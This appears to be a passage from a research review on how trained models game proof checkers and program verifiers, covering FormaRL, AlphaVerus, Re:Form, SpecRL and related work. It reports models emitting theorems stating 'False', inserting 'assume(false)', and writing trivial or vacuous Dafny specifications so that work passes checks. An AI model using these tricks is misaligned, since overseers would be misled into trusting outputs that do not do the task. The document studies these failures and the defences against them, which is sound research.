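Researchers can directly test whether an answer relies on its sources by altering a fact in them. In the bridge example, a researcher would change 1932 to another year in every passage and ask again. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applied this test to six open models. It counted a claim as coming from the passages if the model reported the new value, and from memory if the model repeated the old one. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to at least 89% of those claims, about as often as they did to claims from the passages.

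The rate of "memory" answers depends on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when the date was 120 to 200 years off. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have read the passage and reasonably rejected an implausible date.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect the memory-based claims with an entailment model, which did no better than chance. They explain this by saying that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with its memory. That explanation doesn't fit this experiment, because the edited passages contradicted the remembered values. The entailment model missed the contradiction, so here it also failed as a support check. The explanation would fit ordinary use, where a correct memory and a correct source agree and a support check rightly passes the citation.

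A model can also know an answer and still follow the passage it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value for 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the edited passage in 191 of those cases. A high score without search tools, like those on BrowseComp, is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent ignores its sources.

Deleting a passage is a weaker test of reliance than changing it, because the model may still get the same answer from memory or another passage. *Search-G1* (2026) uses deletion in its training reward but avoids part of this problem by giving credit for relying on evidence only when the model could not answer without searching. It also rewards direct answers when no search is needed. The resulting agents made fewer searches in the main comparisons, and their answers depended more on the evidence they retrieved.

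## Formal mathematics that compiles but states something else

A proof checker establishes that a formal proof supports the claim attached to it, which a citation check cannot do. The weak point is the claim itself, a formal statement written in code.

Lean is a programming language for writing formal mathematics. Its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

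The difference between the intended statement and the formal one can be tiny. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. It still compiles because a statement only needs to be well formed, although no proof of it could compile.

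Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements. When a model translates a statement without proving it, it writes the keyword `sorry` in place of the proof, and Lean accepts the result with a warning. Compiling therefore confirms only that a well-formed statement exists, not that it matches the original mathematics.

### Training on the compiler alone

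*FormaRL* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to translate math problems into Lean without showing them any human translations. For each problem, the model writes four formal statements. The Lean compiler checks each one, and an LLM judge decides whether it has the same conditions and conclusion as the original. The reward is 1 if the statement passes both checks and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty on 859 problems from two collections, miniF2F (mostly competition problems) and ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics).

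They then removed one check at a time. The table gives the results on ProofNet, with one attempt per problem.

| Reward during training | Compiles | Judged consistent | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.43% | – | 1.62% |
| Compiler check only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Consistency check only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Both checks | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

The 26.15% comes from the main results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. The ablation lists a different starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the compiler rates match to two decimal places, so the last row may describe the Coder model.

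With only the compiler check, the model learned to give the same irrelevant statement, `False`, for every problem. In Lean, `False` is a proposition that has no proof, but a theorem stating it always compiles if `sorry` takes the place of the proof. In the published example, the problem concerns a function whose imaginary part is constant. The model gave its theorem a name that is nearly on topic, `realPartConstantImpliesConstant`, but the theorem states only `False`.

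With only the consistency check, the model copied sentences from the problem into its answers, and one answer out of 371 compiled. The judge accepted about three-quarters of the copied answers, although its instructions were to reject anything in a weird format.

The first result is easy to explain. A faithful statement needs the exact names that Mathlib uses, and models often get them wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o preserved the meaning of a problem but wrote `is_open` where Mathlib now has `IsOpen`. A trivial statement avoids this problem, and the prompt included one, 1 + 1 = 2, as an example of the format. About a fifth of the starting model's statements on miniF2F also compiled, so training had successes to reinforce from the beginning.

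This is unusually clean evidence that training led a model to write statements that compile but are unfaithful, because the compiler worked as designed and only the reward changed between runs. By contrast, Sahoo and Shenk's legal model changed its answer length and format along with its citations, Liu and colleagues' search agents almost never committed the violation under study, and Egashira and colleagues had to break their checker on purpose. Before training, the percentages work out to nine compiling statements, six of which passed the consistency check. After training on the compiler alone, all 371 compiled and none passed. This also meets the stricter definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, because the trained model produced fewer faithful statements than the starting model.

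The experiment is narrow, however. Huang and colleagues report one result per reward for a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on problems from its own training set. The reward had no other term on which `False` could have scored lower, and no KL penalty held the model near its starting point. A developer would spot `False` immediately. A plausible statement with one condition missing would be much harder to notice, and this run does not show whether training on the compiler would produce more such statements.

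Adding the judge prevented the collapse, but it did not make the statements reliable. The sample output from the model trained on both checks looks like a real formalization of the same problem, but it translates "the imaginary part is constant" as "if f(z) = f(w), then f(z) and f(w) have the same imaginary part", which is true of every function. Another hypothesis requires every set of complex numbers to be open. The theorem is vacuously true because no function can meet that condition. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the judge accepted this output.

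### How well the judge detects wrong statements

Huang and colleagues measured their judges' recall, the share of correct translations accepted, and specificity, the share of wrong ones rejected. They produced the wrong translations by having a language model add, remove or alter conditions in existing statements. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the judge they used for evaluation, had a specificity of 92.22% on miniF2F and 79.68% on ProofNet. DeepSeek-V3, which supplied most of the training rewards, reached 98.57% and 93.53%.

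Those figures are for a single attempt. Benchmarks often allow eight and count a problem as solved if any attempt passes. If all eight translations are wrong and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it rejects every one on miniF2F is

0.9222⁸ = 0.5231

so specificity falls to 52.31%. On ProofNet it falls to 0.7968⁸, or 16.25%. A model that compiled eight wrong translations of every ProofNet problem could therefore score about 84%. In practice the judge probably makes similar mistakes on similar translations, which would make the drop smaller. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by sending the judge only the first statement that compiles.

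They also reviewed samples by hand. Among statements that compiled, the reviewers accepted 38.8% from a FormaRL model, while the Qwen judge accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, a model trained on example translations, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points too high for both models, so reinforcement learning had not widened the gap. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. That conclusion is fair, but the test is weak because it used about 100 samples per model, too few to rule out a change of several points, and did not use the judge that had supplied most of the rewards.

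The trained model's score also depends on the judge. On 1,000 textbook problems from outside the training set, one FormaRL model scored 8.6% and RAutoformalizer 6.2% with Qwen as the judge, but the scores were 5.4% and 5.1% with DeepSeek-V3.

Training with a weaker judge had a milder version of the ablation's effect. After training with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 18.6% of a model's statements on the textbook problems compiled and 9.6% passed both checks. After training with Qwen, the weaker judge, 28.5% compiled and 11.7% passed both. The number of compiling but inconsistent statements for every consistent one therefore rose from 0.94 to 1.44. Qwen scored both models, which should have favored the one trained with Qwen as the judge.

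### Adding the rewards or grading them

FormaRL gives no credit for passing one check. Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, add the two results together instead:

reward = (1 if the judge accepts the meaning) + (1 if the statement compiles)

`False` scores 1 out of 2 every time. Suppose a model's honest translations pass the compiler 5% of the time and the judge 60% of the time. They average 0.65, which is less than `False` gets. Under FormaRL's rule, `False` scores 0, so an honest attempt is better as long as it sometimes passes both checks.

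Mathesis did not collapse in this way. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (Su, Zhang and Lyu, 2026) tested its 7-billion-parameter model on problems from China's college entrance exam. Of the model's statements, 84.1% compiled, and 49.8% both compiled and passed an LLM judge. One likely reason is that a model whose statements already mostly compile has little to gain from `False`. Yu and colleagues' method also penalises drift from the starting model.

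A second stage of Mathesis training favours statements that an automated prover can prove. That excludes `False`, but it can reward statements that are too easy. In an example Yu and colleagues give from another model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, the problem is to prove that a sequence is arithmetic, but the formal version already assumes this, so a prover would succeed at once. To limit this risk, Yu and colleagues send the prover only statements that have passed both the compiler and a semantic check.

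Su and colleagues use a graded reward in their own training. A statement that does not compile gets 0, and one that compiles gets a score between 0 and 1 from a judge that compares it with a reference translation. Their example is a Putnam competition problem about a set S of rational numbers that is closed under addition and multiplication. The problem assumes that for every rational r, exactly one of these holds: r is in S, −r is in S, or r = 0. It asks for a proof that S is the set of positive rationals. The model's version says "at least one" instead of "exactly one", and the judge gave it 0.5 for being partly correct.

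The model's statement is false because the set of all rationals meets every condition. The judge also marked it down for combining the two closure conditions into one, although this doesn't change the logic. If half marks are available, a simplified statement that always compiles and scores 0.5 would score higher on average than a faithful one that compiles less than half the time.

Su and colleagues emphasise that the share of statements that compile can exceed the share that are faithful by more than 30 percentage points. In their best training recipe, reinforcement learning widened this gap on the exam problems from 20.8 to 26.2 points, but the share of faithful statements also rose, from 41.0% to 51.4%. There were about 0.51 unfaithful compiling statements for every faithful one both before and after reinforcement learning, so the wider gap does not mean that training favoured unfaithful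 statements.

### Training the model to criticise its own statements

*ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a formal statement, criticise it and revise it within one answer. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and a judge finds it consistent with the original problem. Each critique also earns 1 if a second judge finds it accurate, because rewarding only the final statement might teach the model to write empty critiques.

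The return for each round combines its own reward with what follows:

return = reward for this round + γ · (return for the next round), limited to the range of the reward

Suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.5, the first critique is wrong, the second is right and the final statement is correct. The final statement gets 1. The second round would get 1.5, which the limit reduces to 1. The first round gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the poor critique lowers that round's score even though the final statement is correct.

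As judged by an LLM, ReForm scored an average of 22.6 points higher than the strongest earlier methods across four benchmarks. Chen and colleagues built a set of 859 expert-labelled statements to test judges, and the best model was right 85.8% of the time. They argue that ReForm's improvement is too large for judging errors to explain, which seems reasonable if those errors affect all the models about equally. A model could exploit the critique reward by writing an obviously bad first draft and then criticising it accurately.

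### Proving that two statements are equivalent

In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) reward a translation only if Lean can derive it from a reference statement and the reference statement from it. People wrote or reviewed the reference statements, and the reward does not use an LLM judge.

1. The software assumes the model's statement, using `sorry` in place of its proof.
2. Lean's search command `exact?` looks for a proof of the reference that uses this assumption.
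3. The software repeats the process in the other direction.

`False` fails this test. Anything follows from a contradiction, so `False` implies the reference, but a true reference does not imply `False`. Without the requirement to use the assumption, any two theorems that Lean could prove separately would count as equivalent.

Over 450 training steps, the smaller model's average score on this test across three benchmarks rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. Su and colleagues note that the test often rejects equivalent statements with different wording because the search finds no proof. It also requires a correct reference for every problem. Wu and colleagues trained partly on statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Chen and colleagues' experts found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's human-written statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's. If a reference omits a condition, a model trained with this reward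 learns to omit it too.

### Errors in benchmark problems

In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) searched five benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all, for such mistakes. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which were confirmed mechanically, for example by a counterexample or a set of contradictory assumptions. These numbers are not error rates, because the variants share many problems and a warning can be a false alarm.

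Some of the defects come from how Lean handles undefined operations. It gives them a default value, so 2/0 = 0, and subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A formula can therefore mean something different in Lean than it would to a mathematician, without causing an error.

Other statements are vacuous. The formal version of one CombiBench problem, about the smallest period of a sequence, assumed that no smaller number was a period. Zero counts as a period under the definition used, so the assumption could never hold and the statement had a trivial proof. Specifications for verified programs can be vacuous in the same way.

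The original problem can also be wrong. The exercise in FormaRL's ablation is to prove that a holomorphic function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. This is false if the set consists of two separate discs, because the function could equal 0 on one and 1 on the other. A faithful translation of the exercise would therefore have no proof.

Auditors also make mistakes. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, and they say the theorem needs this condition. But the theorem holds without the condition given the axiom of choice, which Mathlib uses, so the formal statement is true and more general than the exercise.

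These defects can raise or lower benchmark scores. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in miniF2F that no prover could solve as written, for example because of missing brackets, and others that were easier than the originals because the translation had dropped part of the goal or added a helpful assumption. The impossible problems lower every score and may eventually attract attention, but people have less reason to recheck the easier ones, which raise scores and have proofs that pass the kernel.

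### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, proved a version of Erdős problem 124 in Lean. The problem had been open for about 30 years. In the Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that someone who knew the problem had to confirm first that the Lean statement was right.

Thomas Bloom, who writes up the problems for the Erdős problems website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle solved the easier one, which appeared in two little-known problem collections from 1997. The harder version, from a 1996 paper, seemed untouched. Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, explained that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result, Brown's criterion.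 Nobody had noticed this until Aristotle found the proof within hours.

The conjecture on the website was itself easier than the one Erdős had probably meant to ask, although Bloom described that as speculation. The mismatch was not a translation error. Boris Alexeev, who ran the system, said he believed the Lean statement faithfully expressed a slightly stronger form of the website's conjecture. There is also no sign that Aristotle had learned to prefer easy versions.

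The case points to a selection effect. If a developer runs a prover on hundreds of open problems, the ones it solves first will tend to include those with accidentally easy statements. An Epoch AI benchmark of open Erdős conjectures, written in Lean, accepts a proof of either the conjecture or its negation, so a misstatement that makes a conjecture false can also produce a "solution".

### Checking the statements of the 2026 results

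On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof came as Lean code, with no paper. The code is 17 million lines long.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the theorem's statement separately from its proof, so nobody had to read all those lines to find out what they proved. The hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted its wording. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained this statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared the statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found an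 exact match. Several proof checkers accepted the proof itself.

This comparison relies on Mathlib's definitions being the ones that experts reviewed. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. This check would have caught any change to a definition in the library.

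Statements are harder to review when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, including those of all 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no general family. In mid-November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and considered the proof itself the best evidence that they were right, because a wrongly defined group would probably leave a real one off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. The proof would not reveal an extra group included by accident, since the theorem would then be weaker but still provable.

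In OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers, 290 results came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, though a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code might assume it did.

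New tools try to make such mismatches visible. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes LeanTrail, which compares each theorem in a paper with the accompanying Lean code. A program finds a short list of Lean statements that might correspond to the theorem, and a language model decides whether any of them means the same thing. The program separately checks, without the language model, whether that statement has a complete proof.

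*ProofVMM* (2026) similarly gives separate scores for how complete a proof is and how faithful its statement is. In one submission it examined, the kernel had accepted 21 supporting theorems, but none was a step towards the target theorem, which remained unproved.

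## Verified programs whose specifications say too little

Program verifiers have the same weak point as proof checkers for mathematics. They can prove that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write that specification, and a useless program can meet a weak one.

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a specification has two main parts. A precondition, marked `requires`, states what must be true of the inputs. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what must then be true of the outputs. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, uses similar conditions. Each verifier turns the program and its specification into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to an automated solver. If the solver proves them all, the program meets its specification on every input that the precondition allows, which a finite set of tests normally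 cannot establish.

Loops usually need extra annotations. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n. To prove that the result is n(n + 1)/2, the programmer also states an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass. Here, the invariant is that the sum after i passes is i(i + 1)/2. Invariants help the solver complete the proof but do not add to what the program is guaranteed to do.

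### A sorting routine

This Dafny routine is supposed to sort a list of whole numbers, but its only postcondition is that the output has the same length as the input.

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures |output| == |input|
{
  output := input;
}
```

The routine returns the list unchanged, and it verifies. A full specification needs two more postconditions:

```
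  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

The first requires ascending order. The second requires the same values as the input, each appearing the same number of times. The table shows which outputs each version of the specification allows for the input [2, 1, 2].

| Output | Same length only | Same length and ascending | Full specification |
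|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 1, 2] | Allowed | Rejected | Rejected |
| [0, 0, 0] | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| [1, 1, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Rejected |
| [1, 2, 2] | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A precondition can also empty a specification. With `requires false`, no input would qualify, so any code at all would verify.

A model can produce a verified but useless program in two ways. If it writes the specification itself, it can weaken the specification until the program passes. If someone else wrote a weak specification, the model can satisfy it without doing the task. Forbidding the model to edit the specification prevents only the first problem.

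### When the model writes the specification

In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs and their specifications into Verus. Few Verus programs existed to learn from, so the system saved the translations that passed the verifier and used some as examples in the next round's prompts, without changing the model's weights.

Three filters, called critique models, examined each translation before it entered the pool. One searched the text for known ways to bypass the verifier. Another, a language model, compared the translation with the original Dafny program. The third, the exploit model, tried to meet the new specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program verified, the system discarded the translation.

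Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without these filters. At first, only one translation used `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept a contradiction as true, so every proof succeeds. That translation entered the pool, later prompts presented it as a good example, and the model soon used the statement in all its programs. When the researchers blocked it, the model began writing trivial specifications and using a rarer debugging statement that allows infinite loops, which let a program pass verification without ever returning an answer.

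The habit spread only through the examples in the prompts, so selection occurred without model training. `assume(false)` also differs from a weak specification, because it leaves the specification unchanged and makes the proof vacuous.

Reinforcement learning can weaken specifications too. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write specifications for finished Dafny programs. One version of the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The verification rate rose, but the model left out conditions that were hard to prove and wrote ones that could not fail. One published specification includes the conditions that −1.111 equals −1.111 and that 500 is at most 5000.

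Yan and colleagues also tracked the share of the model's specifications that were at least as strong as a reference. This share kept falling under the verifier-only reward, but stopped falling when a reward for strength was added. The comparison is good evidence that the verifier-only reward moved the model towards weaker specifications. The checker worked as designed, as it did in the formal mathematics experiment that produced irrelevant theorem statements.

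### When the specification is fixed but weak

In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write Dafny programs for specifications it could not change. The model received a programming problem in English, the specification and an empty program to fill in. The reward was 1 if the program verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Changing a precondition or postcondition also earned 0, as did bypasses such as `assume false`. Tan trained the model using GRPO with no KL penalty on 618 problems and held out another 265 for testing.

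| Point in training | Average training reward | Average held-out reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.022 |
| Step 430, the best held-out result | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| Step 500, the end | 0.752 | 0.539 |

These average rewards can be higher than the share of programs that verified, because programs that only compile earn 0.1. If a share p of the programs verifies and all the others compile, the average is p + 0.1(1 − p). For an average reward of 0.581, the share that verified is therefore between 53.4%, if all the others compiled, and 58.1%, if none did.

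Tan interprets the end of the run as overfitting, since the training reward rose while the held-out reward fell. But the fall amounts to only about 11 of the 265 problems, and step 430 was the best of about 100 checkpoints, so chance could explain much of it. A more serious concern is that the held-out problems came from the same source as the training problems and had the same kinds of weak specification, so a high score on them did not show that the model could solve the problems described in English.

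To see where the reward came from, Tan read the answers that the software had logged throughout training as the model attempted the five held-out problems. The programs soon became short and then hardly changed. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was `result >= 0`, and the model's entire program was `result := 0`. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed ab − a − b + 1 and required the result to equal the helper's output, so the model's program just called the helper.

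Tan lists three patterns, to which the last column of this table adds whether the program does the task.

| Pattern | Weakness in the set-up | What the model did | Does the program do the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial specification | The postcondition allows wrong answers | Returned a constant | No |
| Specification leakage | A helper in the specification already gives the answer | Called the helper | Yes, if the helper is correct |
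| Optimising for the build | Code that compiles earns 0.1 without verifying | Settled on templates that compile | Not established |

Tan counts all three patterns as specification hacking, but leakage only makes the exercise too easy. The resulting program can still be correct, and its proof supports the claim that it is. Only the trivial specification lets a program that returns wrong answers earn full reward.

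Five problems are too few to show how much of the reward came from each pattern. Almost none of the model's solutions passed verification before training, so there is also no earlier mix of real and empty solutions to compare with. The experiment shows that empty solutions earned reward and that the trained model produced some, but not how common they became.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate problems from a wider benchmark on difficulty, leakage and how faithfully the specification matched the English description. Of 2,334 problems, 1,149 passed the filter. Only 196 of the 677 problems from APPS, the collection used in the first run, passed. In a new training run on the problems that passed, held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

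The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much of the reward came from hacking, because the filter also removed easy problems, the new set drew on seven other sources, and the output format changed. Running the first model's verified programs on ordinary tests for the original problems would measure this more directly.

### Comparing with a reference specification

The additional reward in Re:Form requires Dafny to prove two implications:

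1. The reference precondition implies the model's precondition.
2. For inputs that meet the reference precondition, the model's postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

The first test stops the model from excluding difficult inputs, so `requires false` fails. The second stops it from dropping guarantees. If the reference for the sorting routine is the full specification, the length condition fails the second test, because a list of the right length may be in the wrong order. An impossible postcondition such as `ensures false` would pass that test, but the program would not verify.

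On a set of harder programs, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with this reward matched or exceeded the reference 7.7% of the time, compared with 4.7% after supervised training alone. The share of its outputs that verified rose from 8.3% to 14.0%. Yan and colleagues also examined 115 failures from a smaller model trained the same way, and classed 60 specifications as weak, 51 as unverifiable and only four as trivial. Some of the 60 may not be weak, since the category includes cases where the comparison failed to parse.

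Claude wrote most of the reference specifications, and Dafny had checked only that the programs satisfied them, so a reference could also be weak. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `findItem`, which reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. Its reference specification required only that a matching item exist whenever the answer was "true", so a program that always answered "false" would satisfy it.

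A model trained with a Re:Form-style reward added the condition that a match in the first position must give "true". This made the specification stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, so there was no further incentive to cover the other positions.

### Testing the specification with wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues test the specification instead of comparing it with a reference. Verification shows that a specification is sound, meaning it allows everything the program does, but not that it is complete, meaning it allows nothing else. To estimate completeness, their software runs the program on an input, replaces the output with a wrong one, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered pair. A complete specification rejects every such pair. Mutation testing changes the program instead of its output.

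The first three rows of the sorting table could serve as such tests. The length condition alone rejects none of these wrong outputs, the length and ascending-order conditions together reject one, and the full specification rejects all three.

An answer earns 0.05 if the software can extract a program from it, 0.15 more if the program compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and up to 0.50 more depending on the share of altered pairs that the specification rejects. With these three tests, the sorting specifications would earn 0.50, 0.67 and 1.00.

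By itself, this formula could still favour empty specifications, because anything that verifies earns at least 0.50 while a good attempt that compiles but fails to verify earns 0.20. Suppose an ambitious specification verifies with probability p and, when it does, rejects every altered pair. Its expected reward is

0.20(1 − p) + 1.00p = 0.20 + 0.80p

This exceeds 0.50 only if p is above 37.5%. On the main test set, even the trained 7-billion-parameter model produced a verified specification only 10.4% of the time.

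Huang and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to vacuous specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`, but this works only if the software recognises them. One of the trivial specifications published with Re:Form requires a list's length to be at least zero, which is always true. A specification like that would still receive 0.50 if the software failed to recognise it as vacuous.

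The table shows the main results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first two columns are averages over single attempts.

| Training | Compiles | Altered pairs rejected | Verifies at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 67.0% | 18.2% | 11.2% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 78.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| SpecRL reward | 78.5% | 24.3% | 16.8% |

The rejection rate is more than twice the 10.4% verification rate, so it apparently includes specifications that did not verify. If programs that do not compile count as rejecting nothing, the rejection rate among programs that compile fell from 27% to 23% with the Re:Form-style reward and rose to 31% with the SpecRL reward.

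Huang and colleagues explain why stronger specifications also helped more programs verify. When one routine calls another, the verifier relies on the second routine's specification and ignores its code. If a routine that finds the largest number in a list guarantees only that its result is at least as large as every element, its caller cannot prove that the result is in the list. In a program with several routines, a weak specification for one can therefore reduce the model's reward by keeping another from verifying.

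They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with parts of the reward removed. When the reward left out the altered pairs, the model's specifications rejected 19.1% of such pairs, compared with 22.2% under the full reward and 17.8% before reinforcement learning. Rewarding verification without measuring the specifications' strength therefore did not make them weaker by this test, unlike in Re:Form. The ban on vacuous specifications may explain the difference, or the model may have written more code that compiled.

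Without the reward for verification, the rejection rate reached 29.4%, but fewer specifications passed verification than before reinforcement learning. A postcondition that no output can satisfy would reject every altered pair, so the tests are useful only alongside the verifier.

The method treats the existing program as correct. If a sorting program dropped duplicates, the tests would count its shortened lists as correct, and the program would fail verification against a correct specification. Yan and colleagues describe a faulty absolute-value routine that returned negative numbers unchanged. Their model wrote a specification that required a nonnegative result, and Dafny rejected the program. The rejection would be useful to a developer, but under both methods the model would not receive the reward for verification.

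### Penalising changes to the specification

In October 2026, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, described a training method in which the model receives the specification and must return it unchanged. Each submission earns

score = Ω − (1 if the specification changed) − (3 if the program bypasses the proof) + (2 if it verifies without a bypass or a changed specification)

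Here Ω is the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets. The software fixes the number of obligations in advance, so the model cannot raise Ω by adding an easy one, such as a loop invariant of `true`.

Suppose a task has two postconditions, in a category with weight 1.0, and one safety condition, in a category with weight 0.5. An honest attempt that fails one postcondition gets

Ω = (1.0 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67

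Deleting the failed postcondition would raise Ω to 1 but incur the first penalty, leaving a score of 0. Adding `assume false` would give 1 − 3 = −2. The honest attempt therefore scores highest, even though it fails verification.

A 35-billion-parameter model trained this way verified 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks that required both code and proof, up from 66.1%. Training it with a pass/fail reward instead raised the rate to only 71.0%. Part of the advantage comes from partial credit, which distinguishes between attempts even when none of them verifies.

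This reward stops the model from weakening the specification, but it does not strengthen one that is already weak. In the Cowbell Packing problem, `result := 0` would earn the maximum score of 3.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether verification accompanied working software. The agent had to fix an issue in a real Python project and write a separate, verified program that modelled the required behaviour. They checked the fix with the project's own tests, which the agent never saw. During training, the share of fixes that passed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of attempts with a verified model rose from 76.1% to 88.1%.

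The tests were part of the training reward, so the better fixes cannot be credited to verification alone. The gap between 72.5% and 88.1% also does not measure how often the specifications were weak. The verifier never checked the fix itself, so a faulty fix could accompany a sound model.

A ban on changes must also cover the definitions that a specification uses. If the postcondition is `Sorted(output)`, a model could leave it unchanged and redefine `Sorted` so that it is always true. Breen and colleagues use an LLM reviewer to catch this, because their automatic comparison covers only the preconditions and postconditions.

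### Detecting empty specifications

Some empty specifications got past the AlphaVerus filters. In *EXVERUS*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) wanted to use the translated programs as a benchmark for proof repair, but found that many had tautological preconditions or postconditions. They asked a language model five times, with slightly different prompts, whether each program's specification made it trivial, and removed the programs for which most answers were yes. This left 67 programs.

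If the judge missed an empty specification 20% of the time and its errors were independent, a majority of five votes would miss it about 6% of the time. Votes from the same model probably share many errors, so the real improvement may be smaller. Yang and colleagues used the filter to clean a test set but did not measure whether training on the cleaned programs would improve the specifications a model writes.

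Hardware engineers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They used model checking, in which a program examines every reachable state of a design to see whether a formula holds. The formula "every request eventually gets a reply" holds vacuously for a chip that never receives a request.

In *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), Beer, Ben-David and colleagues showed how to detect such cases automatically. Their method replaces part of the formula, here "gets a reply", with "false" and runs the check again. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference to the result. In their experience, about 20% of formulas were trivially valid, and each of these pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

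The same test would catch a Dafny condition of the form "A or true", which one of the Re:Form models wrote repeatedly. Replacing A with "false" leaves the condition true. But the test would miss `result >= 0`, because a program could violate it by returning −1.

Most of the remedies therefore need another source of information about what the program should do. The table shows each remedy applied to the sorting specification that requires only that the output have the right length.

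| Remedy | What it takes as correct | Would it catch the length-only specification? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity detection | Nothing beyond the specification and the program | No, because a program can violate it |
| Filter from Yang and colleagues | A language model's judgement of what is trivial | Perhaps not, because it is not a tautology |
| Exploit model from Aggarwal and colleagues | The assumption that no trivial program should pass | Yes, if it tries returning the input unchanged |
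| Filter from Tan | The English description, as a language model reads it | Probably |
| Reward from Yan and colleagues | The reference specification | Yes, if the reference requires ascending order |
| Reward from Huang and colleagues | The existing program | Yes, if some altered outputs have the right length |
| Reward from Ma and colleagues | The specification it receives | No |

### Running time and memory

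Even the full sorting specification does not limit running time. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy the specification, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 quintillion orders.

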